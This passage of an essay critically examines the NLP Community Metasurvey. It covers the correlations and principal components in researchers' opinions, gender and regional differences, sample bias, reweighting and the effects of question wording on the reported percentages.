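| The field focuses too much on scale | Carbon emissions should be a major concern | +0.38 |
| A text-only model could understand language | Some problems will require linguistic structure | −0.38 |
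| A text-only model could understand language | The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
| Some problems will require linguistic structure | NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | +0.35 |
| A text-only model could understand language | Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough | +0.30 |

These correlations are moderate. If everyone had simply agreed or disagreed with each statement, a correlation of −0.38 would mean that about 31% of those who thought a text-only model could understand language also called linguistic structure necessary, compared with about 69% of the rest. Knowing one answer would help in guessing the other, but the guess would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

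Chance is unlikely to explain any of the correlations in the table. With 327 respondents, a correlation above 0.11 or below -0.11 is statistically significant. The 32 statements form 496 pairs, so about 25 would be significant even if no two opinions were related, but those correlations would hardly ever reach 0.30. Michael and colleagues placed opt-outs in the middle of the answer scale and found that leaving them out made almost no difference.

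The table omits a published correlation of +0.38 between thinking most NLP research is dubious and thinking a multimodal model could understand language. This figure is hard to believe and may be a labelling mistake, because no similar correlation appears for the text-only model, even though answers to the two statements about understanding were correlated.

To explain the link between the complaints about industry and scale, Michael and colleagues suggest that some respondents resented companies' influence partly because companies lead large, expensive research. The figures would fit the reverse equally well, with people disliking scale because it gives companies power. But they make it unlikely that both complaints simply came from working outside industry. Working in industry had a correlation of −0.25 with the complaint about private firms. Its correlation with the complaint about scale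 was at most 0.19 in size, because it isn't among the ten strongest group correlations, the smallest of which was 0.19. A common cause contributes roughly the product of its two correlations, here at most 0.25 × 0.19, or about 0.05 of the 0.43 correlation between the two complaints.

### Four patterns across the whole questionnaire

Principal component analysis finds patterns across all the answers at once. With only two statements, one could plot each respondent as a point, with one answer on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If the two opinions went together, the points would form a long, narrow cloud, and the line along its length would be the first principal component, because people differ most in that direction. With more statements the cloud has more dimensions, but the method still finds the direction in which people differ most, then the direction at right angles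 to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A component's share of variance is the fraction of the total variation between respondents that lies along it.

Michael and colleagues converted each answer to a number from −1 ("disagree") to 1 ("agree"), with opt-outs at 0. They also included background details such as gender and job sector, coded as 0 or 1, for a total of 101 features per person. They gave the four largest components informal names.

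| Component | Share of variance | Strongest items |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalism | 11.7% | Text-only and multimodal models could understand language; carbon is not a major concern; there is not too much focus on scale; linguistic structure is not necessary |
| Concern about fast progress | 5.5% | AGI should be a priority; recent work is a step towards it; releasing easily misused systems is unethical; carbon is a major concern; revolutionary change is plausible |
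| Deep learning pessimism | 5.2% | Research on explainable models and on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track; most NLP research is dubious; an AI catastrophe is plausible; NLP's future impact will not be good |
| Jaded empiricism | 4.0% | Predicting psychological characteristics is not inherently unethical; most NLP research is dubious; research on explainable models and on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track; the respondent has 21 or more publications |

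Each item has a weight, and a person's score is the weighted sum of their answers. In the scaling component the weights are 0.36 and 0.29 for the two statements on understanding, and −0.29, −0.28 and −0.26 for carbon, focus on scale and linguistic structure. Someone who firmly took the listed side on all five would get 0.36 + 0.29 + 0.29 + 0.28 + 0.26 = 1.48 from them. Someone who firmly agreed with all five statements, and so thought models could understand language but also worried about carbon and scale, would get 0.65 − 0.83 = −0.18, close to the middle. (The method measures scores from the average respondent, which shifts everyone's equally.)

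The name "scaling maximalism" is misleading for this component, because its five strongest items don't include the statement that scaling up existing techniques will be enough. Too few people agreed with that statement for it to separate respondents much. A high score indicates general confidence in large language models, and most people with that confidence probably still doubted that scaling would be enough.

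### Optimists and pessimists

Michael and colleagues infer from the correlations that there may be distinct "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions on language models (LMs). Optimists would believe that scaling up could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. Pessimists would believe that scaling gets too much priority, that AGI is less likely and that the field should look to linguistics and other sciences. Michael and colleagues add that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

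They support this caution with the small shares of variance. The four components in the table cover 26.4% between them, the largest eight cover 41.1%, and it takes 34 to reach 80%. The scaling component is still much too large to be an accident. If the 101 features had been unrelated and equally variable, the largest component in a sample of this size would have covered about

(1 + √(101 ÷ 327))² ÷ 101 ≈ 2.4%.

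Some features varied more than others, so the true level expected from chance is somewhat higher, and the component at 4.0% is much less certain than the one at 11.7%.

The component's small share of the variation is weak evidence against camps, however. The questionnaire also covered anonymous review, job losses and psychological profiling, and two groups could disagree strongly about scale without disagreeing about those. Ten more statements about scale would have raised the share even if everyone's opinions were the same. PhilPapers' *factor analysis* of the philosophers' survey includes a similar warning that such results are "strongly dependent on the choice of questions". Including respondents' background details also lowered the share, since no pattern of opinion can account for much of the variation in where people live.

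Even if a component had explained a large share of the variation in answers, that would not have proved that camps existed, because people can be spread evenly along a component or bunched at its ends. *What Do Philosophers Think?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls it unfortunate that Bourget and Chalmers did not plot where individuals fell in the philosophers' results. Michael and colleagues did not publish such a plot either, so we cannot tell whether NLP researchers formed two groups or one broad range.

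The agreement figures are a better test. 51% thought a text-only model could understand language and only 17% accepted scaling maximalism, so, ignoring opt-outs, at least two-thirds of those optimistic about understanding must have rejected scaling maximalism. Some of them may have thought scaling would solve most problems but not all, which would still make them optimists in Michael and colleagues' sense. But the simplified calculation for linguistic structure leaves about 31% of respondents with one optimistic and one pessimistic answer on just two statements, and each further statement would add to this mixed group. "Optimist" and "pessimist" therefore fit the ends of a range better than they fit two groups that include most researchers.

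Philosophers' opinions seem to have been more orderly than NLP researchers'. Bourget and Chalmers reported in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in individuals' views. But the comparison is not fair, because for questions with more than two answers, PhilPapers' early analysis used whichever answer correlated most strongly with other questions, which makes opinions look more orderly.

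Field (2025) later surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and reported two worldviews, one of AI as a "controllable tool" and the other of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The evidence was a network of correlations in which a link needed a strength of only 0.25, a threshold that every pair in the first table above would meet. The two groups also overlapped. The "tool" view included the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which 43% agreed with, and the "agent" view included the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, which 77% agreed with. If the same people answered both, at least 20% held a defining belief from each side. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, and their answers were far from everyone else's on several statements, which would have strengthened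 the correlations.

### Catastrophe and doubts about research

The statement about an AI catastrophe is among the strongest items of the component called deep learning pessimism, with a weight of 0.25, and not of the scaling component. One might have expected the people who feared a catastrophe to be those most impressed by large models. People who scored high on deep learning pessimism also doubted the research meant to make AI systems understandable and the value of NLP research in general.

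These opinions are consistent with each other, because a disastrous decision is easier to imagine if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions and the people working on the problem are taking the wrong approach. A habit of agreeing with statements is a less likely explanation, because people with high scores tended to disagree that NLP's future impact would be good.

The published lists stop at five items, which limits what one can conclude from them. The fifth item of the scaling component has a weight of 0.26, so the catastrophe statement could have almost the same weight and still be missing from the list. The four statements on AGI and major risks were also positively correlated with each other, so respondents who feared catastrophe were somewhat more likely to see progress towards AGI.

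### Men and women, regions and employers

The largest published group difference was between the United States, where 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, and Europe, where 31% did. The field as a whole was evenly split on the question.

Men and women also differed on many statements. All the gaps in this table are statistically significant.

| Statement, in brief | Women (%) | Men (%) |
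|---|---|---|
| Some problems will require linguistic structure | 65 | 42 |
| A text-only model could understand language | 37 | 58 |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 21 | 43 |
| Carbon emissions should be a major concern | 78 | 51 |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 74 | 53 |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on circulating papers | 77 | 58 |

Women were also more likely than men to think expert-designed biases are necessary (62% versus 49%) and to expect linguistics or cognitive science to inspire a leading system by 2030 (69% versus 57%), but these gaps could be due to chance. Respondents predicted, on average, that 38% would agree with the statement on linguistic structure, which was close to the share of men who agreed and far below the share of women. They therefore underestimated support for linguistics mainly because they misjudged women's views.

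The sample included 218 men and only 81 women, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Respondents were not a random sample of the field, but even if they had been, the 23-point gap on linguistic structure would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

Academia and industry differed most over private firms' influence (82% against 58%). A catastrophe seemed plausible to 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in NLP. The overall figure was 36%, which implies roughly 33% among respondents who weren't women and 30% among those who didn't consider themselves part of such a minority. Some women may have counted themselves as a minority in NLP, so the two groups may overlap.

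Despite these gaps, no group membership correlated with any answer more strongly than 0.25 in either direction. Even when two groups differ by 20 points, people within each group still disagree a great deal. Someone who guessed that every woman thought linguistic structure necessary and every man did not would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A colleague's view on whether text-only models can understand language would predict their answer about linguistic structure better than their gender would. Michael and colleagues also conclude that opinions varied more within groups than between them.

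### Why the groups might have differed

Michael and colleagues suggest reasons for a few of the differences, but these are conjectures, because the survey did not ask people to explain their answers. They suggest that women may have favoured anonymous review because they had experienced or feared discrimination as authors. On catastrophe, they suggest that women and minorities may doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because past technology has harmed them disproportionately. The 2022 version adds that minorities might expect to suffer before society as a whole does. That expectation would be a good reason to worry about AI, but it less clearly explains why someone would expect a disaster on the scale of nuclear war.

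The gender gap in optimism also appears outside NLP. In a Pew Research Center survey of AI experts published in 2025, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, according to eWeek. Among the general public, the figures were 22% and 12%, a similar ratio. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows that the public's gender gap persisted in February 2026. An explanation specific to NLP, such as bias in reviewing, therefore cannot account for women's greater concern about AI in general. But a general difference in optimism does not easily explain why more women thought linguistic structure was necessary.

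If women in the sample were more likely to study linguistic questions, their training could explain that gap without any direct effect of gender. The team asked about subfields, but the paper does not compare men and women within the same subfield, or Americans and Europeans of the same gender.

Different definitions of "understand" could explain the gap between the United States and Europe. Højer and colleagues found no significant regional differences in which criteria researchers considered relevant to intelligence. This counts slightly against that explanation, though the finding concerns intelligence, not understanding. Researchers can evidently agree on the criteria for intelligence and still disagree about whether a machine meets them. Career stage had no significant effect on most of the criteria either, yet about 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77%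 of senior researchers said they were not.

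## How far the percentages represent the field

If the 327 respondents had been a random sample of the target population, the survey's percentages would usually be accurate to within about 5 points. For a view that half the field holds, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points,

and it is smaller for lopsided opinions. But this margin covers only the luck of the draw, and nobody drew this sample. The respondents, 5.2% of the target population, were people who happened to hear about the survey and chose to spend 20 minutes on it. If people with certain opinions were more likely to do that, the percentages are biased, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would probably have had the same bias.

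Michael and colleagues' charts include 95% confidence intervals calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of respondents at random from the actual ones and recalculating the result each time. The intervals show how much the figures might vary between similar groups of volunteers, but not how far volunteers differ from everyone else. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's current ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), allows margins of error for volunteer samples only if researchers explain the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions.

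### How a small bias becomes a large error

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use a formula that splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ.

Here N is the population size, n is the number of respondents, σ measures how much opinions vary (0.5 when the population is evenly split), and ρ is the correlation between holding an opinion and answering the survey. For the NLP survey, the square root is √((6,323 − 327) ÷ 327), or about 4.3, so the error on an evenly split question is about 2.1 times ρ.

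Suppose half the field agrees with a statement, and 6% of those who agree answer the survey but only 4.3% of those who disagree do. About 190 supporters and 137 opponents would respond, and measured agreement would be 58% instead of 50%. The correlation ρ between agreeing and responding is less than 0.04 in this example, yet the result is as unreliable as one from a random sample of about 38 people.

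Bradley and colleagues studied a survey of Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 points. A panel recruited by post, with about 1,000 responses per round, stayed close to the official figures. Bradley and colleagues could use those figures to calculate ρ for each survey. There is no official count of what NLP researchers believe, so nobody can calculate ρ for the NLP survey.

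### Who answered

Michael and colleagues compared their respondents with the membership of the ACL in summer 2021.

| | Respondents (%) | ACL members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 35 |
| Europe | 23 | 29 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 26 |
| China | 3 | 9 |
| India | 1 | 5 |
| Japan | 0.8 | 5 |
| Students | 35 | 53 |

The 2022 version of the paper calls membership a "rough proxy", because many members have not published two recent papers and some people who have may not be members. Students may therefore be less underrepresented than they appear. The shortage of people from Asia is harder to dismiss. The team noticed it while the survey was open and tried to correct it by posting on WeChat and emailing prolific authors, but received few responses from Asia. Michael and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues (2022), who found that American and Chinese machine learning researchers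 cite largely separate groups of people. If NLP is divided in the same way, the survey mostly describes one side.

Some other surveys of NLP researchers have overrepresented Europe. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), which had 144 respondents, did so despite efforts to recruit widely, and the survey by Højer and colleagues did too. Anyone who compares their results with those of 2022 is therefore partly comparing Europeans with Americans.

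The sample seems to have been more representative by gender. Women were 25% of respondents and 24% of attendees at the ACL's 2017 conference in Vancouver, though that comparison is old and indirect.

There are no figures for the whole field to compare with respondents' other characteristics. Of the respondents, 73% worked or studied in academia, 41% were faculty or senior managers, and 39% had more than 20 NLP publications. The personal invitations to prolific authors probably raised the last two figures. Michael and colleagues think academics and senior people were overrepresented but do not know by how much. Correcting the mix of employers would not overturn the majority who said private firms have too much influence, since most respondents in industry agreed too.

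More than three-quarters of respondents followed NLP on Twitter. Michael and colleagues argue that a survey biased towards Twitter users could still help improve the field's public discussion, since much of it took place there. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it implies that the percentages describe the people who followed that discussion, while the paper repeatedly draws conclusions about "the community".

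### Reweighting one answer

Reweighting means counting some respondents more and others less, so that each group has the same share of the sample as of the population. The statement that a text-only model could understand language is a good test, because Americans and Europeans differed so much on it. Agreement was 61% in the United States, 31% in Europe and 51% overall. The paper does not give a figure for the remaining 19% of respondents, but it follows from the others:

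(51 − 0.58 × 61 − 0.23 × 31) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 45%.

With the ACL's regional shares, agreement becomes

0.35 × 61 + 0.29 × 31 + 0.36 × 45 ≈ 46%.

A narrow majority becomes a narrow minority, but opinion is still close to evenly split. Other answers would probably change less, because among the ten strongest demographic correlations that Michael and colleagues list, only those for this statement and the similar one on multimodal models involve region.

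The 45% is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Rounding in the published figures alone means it could be anywhere from about 40% to 49%. It also comes from only about 60 people, who represent 36% of the field. Fewer than half of them are in Asia or the Pacific, compared with nearly three-quarters of ACL members outside the United States and Europe. If true agreement among that 36% were 30%, the total would be 41%, and if it were 60%, the total would be 52%.

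### Why the team did not reweight

Michael and colleagues considered a correction of this kind but decided against it. They had no data on the makeup of the target population, and they thought using ACL membership instead could introduce a new bias.

That is a good reason not to replace the published figures, but the team could have collected the missing data. It had a list of eligible authors from the ACL Anthology, where papers normally give their authors' affiliations. The team could have estimated the field's mix of countries and employers to within about 6 percentage points by looking up 300 authors chosen at random. It had already searched by hand for the email addresses of several hundred authors. The team could also have invited a random sample from the list and compared their answers with those of respondents who came through Twitter. The organisers of the philosophers' 2020 survey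 emailed everyone on a list of 7,685 people, and 23% completed the survey.

The team also worried about noise, because so few people responded from some places. The 0.8% of respondents from Japan are two or three people. If three people were weighted to represent Japan's 5% of the membership, one of them changing an answer would move the overall result by 1.7 points. This objection is decisive against weighting by country but weaker against weighting by broad region, as in the calculation above, where no respondent counts as more than about two people.

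Their best argument is that the few respondents in Asia were probably unusual for their region. Many may have had ties to the team or followed the same English-language discussions as the Americans. Giving their answers more weight would then make the sample look more balanced without adding the missing opinions.

Research on public opinion polls supports this worry. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested several weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews with volunteers, using 24 questions for which government surveys provided reliable answers. The average error was 8.4 points without weighting, and no method brought it below 6. The choice of characteristics mattered more than the statistical method. On questions about political engagement, weighting by demographic characteristics such as age, sex and education reduced an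 error of 22.3 points by only 2.9, while adding political characteristics such as party reduced it by 11.7. Mercer and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which demographic weighting sometimes made results worse.

For NLP researchers, the equivalent of political party might be subfield or closeness to the companies that train large models, and the team had no population figures for either. According to a 2024 brief from OPRE, a US government research office, one common method relies on estimating each person's chance of taking part, which can't be known for volunteers, and some researchers fear that people could manipulate such methods to change the results.

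Leaving the figures unweighted gives the United States a weight of 58%, which is almost certainly too high. Printing the raw and reweighted figures side by side would have been the best solution, because readers could then have seen which results depended on the mix of regions. Michael and colleagues did put breakdowns by group on the survey's website, so readers can check some of this themselves.

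### What the wording and the scale did to the answers

Even a perfect sample can give misleading percentages if the questions are poor. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues by the designers of one of the vaccine surveys, objects that the formula Bradley and colleagues used does not account for errors other than sampling bias. Vaccination is also much easier to ask about than the future of a research field, since people usually know whether they have been vaccinated.

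Michael and colleagues defend their strongly worded statements by arguing that controversies are about strong opinions. They say that asking for agreement or disagreement gave every statement the same format and made predictions simple. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010), Saris, Revilla and colleagues note that more than five decades of research has documented acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of content, in answers to agree/disagree questions. They tested questions with answer options specific to their subject, and concluded that these were better.

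In the NLP survey, a question of that kind might have been "How much does the field focus on scaling?", with answers from "far too little" through "about right" to "far too much". This would also have separated people who thought the focus was right from people who wanted more of it, since both had to disagree with the survey's statement that there was too much. Respondents could still have predicted what percentage would answer "too much" or "far too much", although the team's format was more convenient.

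The results limit how much acquiescence can have inflated agreement. Someone who agreed with every statement would have agreed that scaled-up existing techniques will be enough, and only 17% did, so at most 17% of respondents can have been agreeing indiscriminately (ignoring opt-outs). If all 17% were, agreement among everyone else that linguistic structure is necessary would be (50 − 17) ÷ 83, or about 40%, instead of 50%. That is an extreme case, since it assumes nobody sincerely believed in scaling maximalism. But the calculation doesn't account for people who agreed out of habit with only some statements.

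The survey had no neutral answer, and Michael and colleagues say this worked, since few people opted out. None of the three ways of opting out was meant for someone who understood the issue, found the statement clear and was torn, so such a person had to pick a weak answer or misdescribe their position. The low rate of opting out shows that people were willing to choose a side, but they may not have had one beforehand.

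Merging weak answers with firm ones hides how many people chose reluctantly. Agreement is 50% if 50 people firmly agree and 50 weakly disagree, and also if 50 weakly agree and 50 firmly disagree, but the first group would be much easier to persuade of the statement. Michael and colleagues ask readers to keep the distinction in mind, and their charts show the four answers separately. They also use all four answers to calculate correlations between opinions, so the merging affects the correlations much less than the headline percentages.

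Respondents also had little time to think. Twenty minutes for 32 statements and 32 predictions is under 19 seconds for each, before counting the questions about their background. This may have encouraged people to replace hard questions with easier ones, a habit described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. For example, judging whether most published NLP research is of dubious value would require considering thousands of papers, so a respondent might instead recall whether the last few they read were good. The team acknowledges this problem but has no real solution to it, although the comment boxes revealed some of the ways people had read the statements.

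Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A respondent might agree with a statement because it belongs to their camp, or disagree because they think too many colleagues take it for granted. The team saw this partly as a reason to use one-sided statements, since it wanted to know who would defend a position that people recognised. That is a reasonable aim for a survey about a field's disputes, but it makes the percentages worse evidence of what researchers would say if they had to bet on the outcome.

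### Whether answers and predictions share the same flaws

Michael and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that these problems "should apply equally to the meta-questions". This is largely right for differences in how people read a statement. Suppose half a field reads "understand" loosely and 70% of that half agree that a model could do it, while the other half reads it strictly and 30% agree. Overall agreement is 50%. If each half assumes that everyone shares its reading, half the predictions will be 70% and half 30%, which average to the correct 50%. But every individual prediction is off by 20 points, so the defence holds for average predictions but not for measures of how well individuals know their field.

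Signalling is a bigger problem. A respondent who has some faith in scaling, but thinks colleagues are too enthusiastic about it, may disagree with the statement to push back. If many people did this while expecting their colleagues to answer sincerely, measured support would be lower than predicted even if everyone had judged private opinion correctly. This could partly explain why respondents overestimated support for scaling maximalism.

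The argument fails altogether for the makeup of the sample, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole target population. Let the true figure be the percentage that would have agreed if everyone in it had taken the survey. Then

predicted − measured = (predicted − true) + (true − measured).

The gap between predicted and published agreement combines respondents' error about their colleagues with the bias of the sample, which the predictions do not correct. On whether a model trained only on text could understand language, respondents predicted 49% agreement and 51% agreed, so they appear to have underestimated agreement by 2 points. If the reweighted figure of 46% is closer to the field's actual view, they overestimated it by 3 points.

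The predictions came from the same volunteers as the answers, so they may not represent the field either. Researchers in China might have had quite different ideas of what their colleagues thought.

One can still calculate how biased the sample would have to be for a prediction to be correct. If 47% of the target population believed that scaling existing techniques would be enough, the population would include about 2,970 supporters and 3,350 opponents. The respondents included about 56 supporters and 271 opponents, ignoring opt-outs. So 1.9% of supporters and 8.1% of opponents would have answered, making opponents more than four times as likely to take part. The table gives the same calculation for several statements.

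| Statement, in brief | Agreed (%) | Predicted (%) | For the prediction to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough | 17 | 47 | Opponents 4.3 times as likely to answer |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 | Supporters 4.0 times as likely |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 | Supporters 3.9 times as likely |
| Most published NLP research is dubious | 67 | 48 | Supporters 2.2 times as likely |
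| Private firms have too much influence | 77 | 61 | Supporters 2.1 times as likely |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50 | 36 | Supporters 1.8 times as likely |
| Some problems will require linguistic structure | 50 | 38 | Supporters 1.6 times as likely |

If ACL membership resembled the target population, people in the United States were about 2.6 times as likely to answer as people elsewhere. But correcting for region moved the result on text-only understanding by only 5 points, as much as if supporters had been 1.2 times as likely to answer as opponents. A bias as large as those in the first three rows would need a cause tied much more closely to opinions than region is.

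Discontent with the field may have affected who responded. Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that researchers who worried about the subject of their survey were more likely to answer it, and people annoyed by benchmarks and scaling may have been especially keen to take the Metasurvey. But 89% of the Metasurvey's respondents thought NLP research had been good for the world, 16 points more than predicted, which would be surprising if the sample were full of discontented researchers.

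The result on linguistic structure is much less secure. Response bias could explain the whole gap between the result and the prediction if supporters were only 1.6 times as likely as opponents to answer the survey, and a smaller bias would be enough if some people agreed out of habit. In the extreme case above, where everyone who accepted scaling maximalism agreed indiscriminately, correcting for habit alone would lower agreement to 40%, two points from the prediction.
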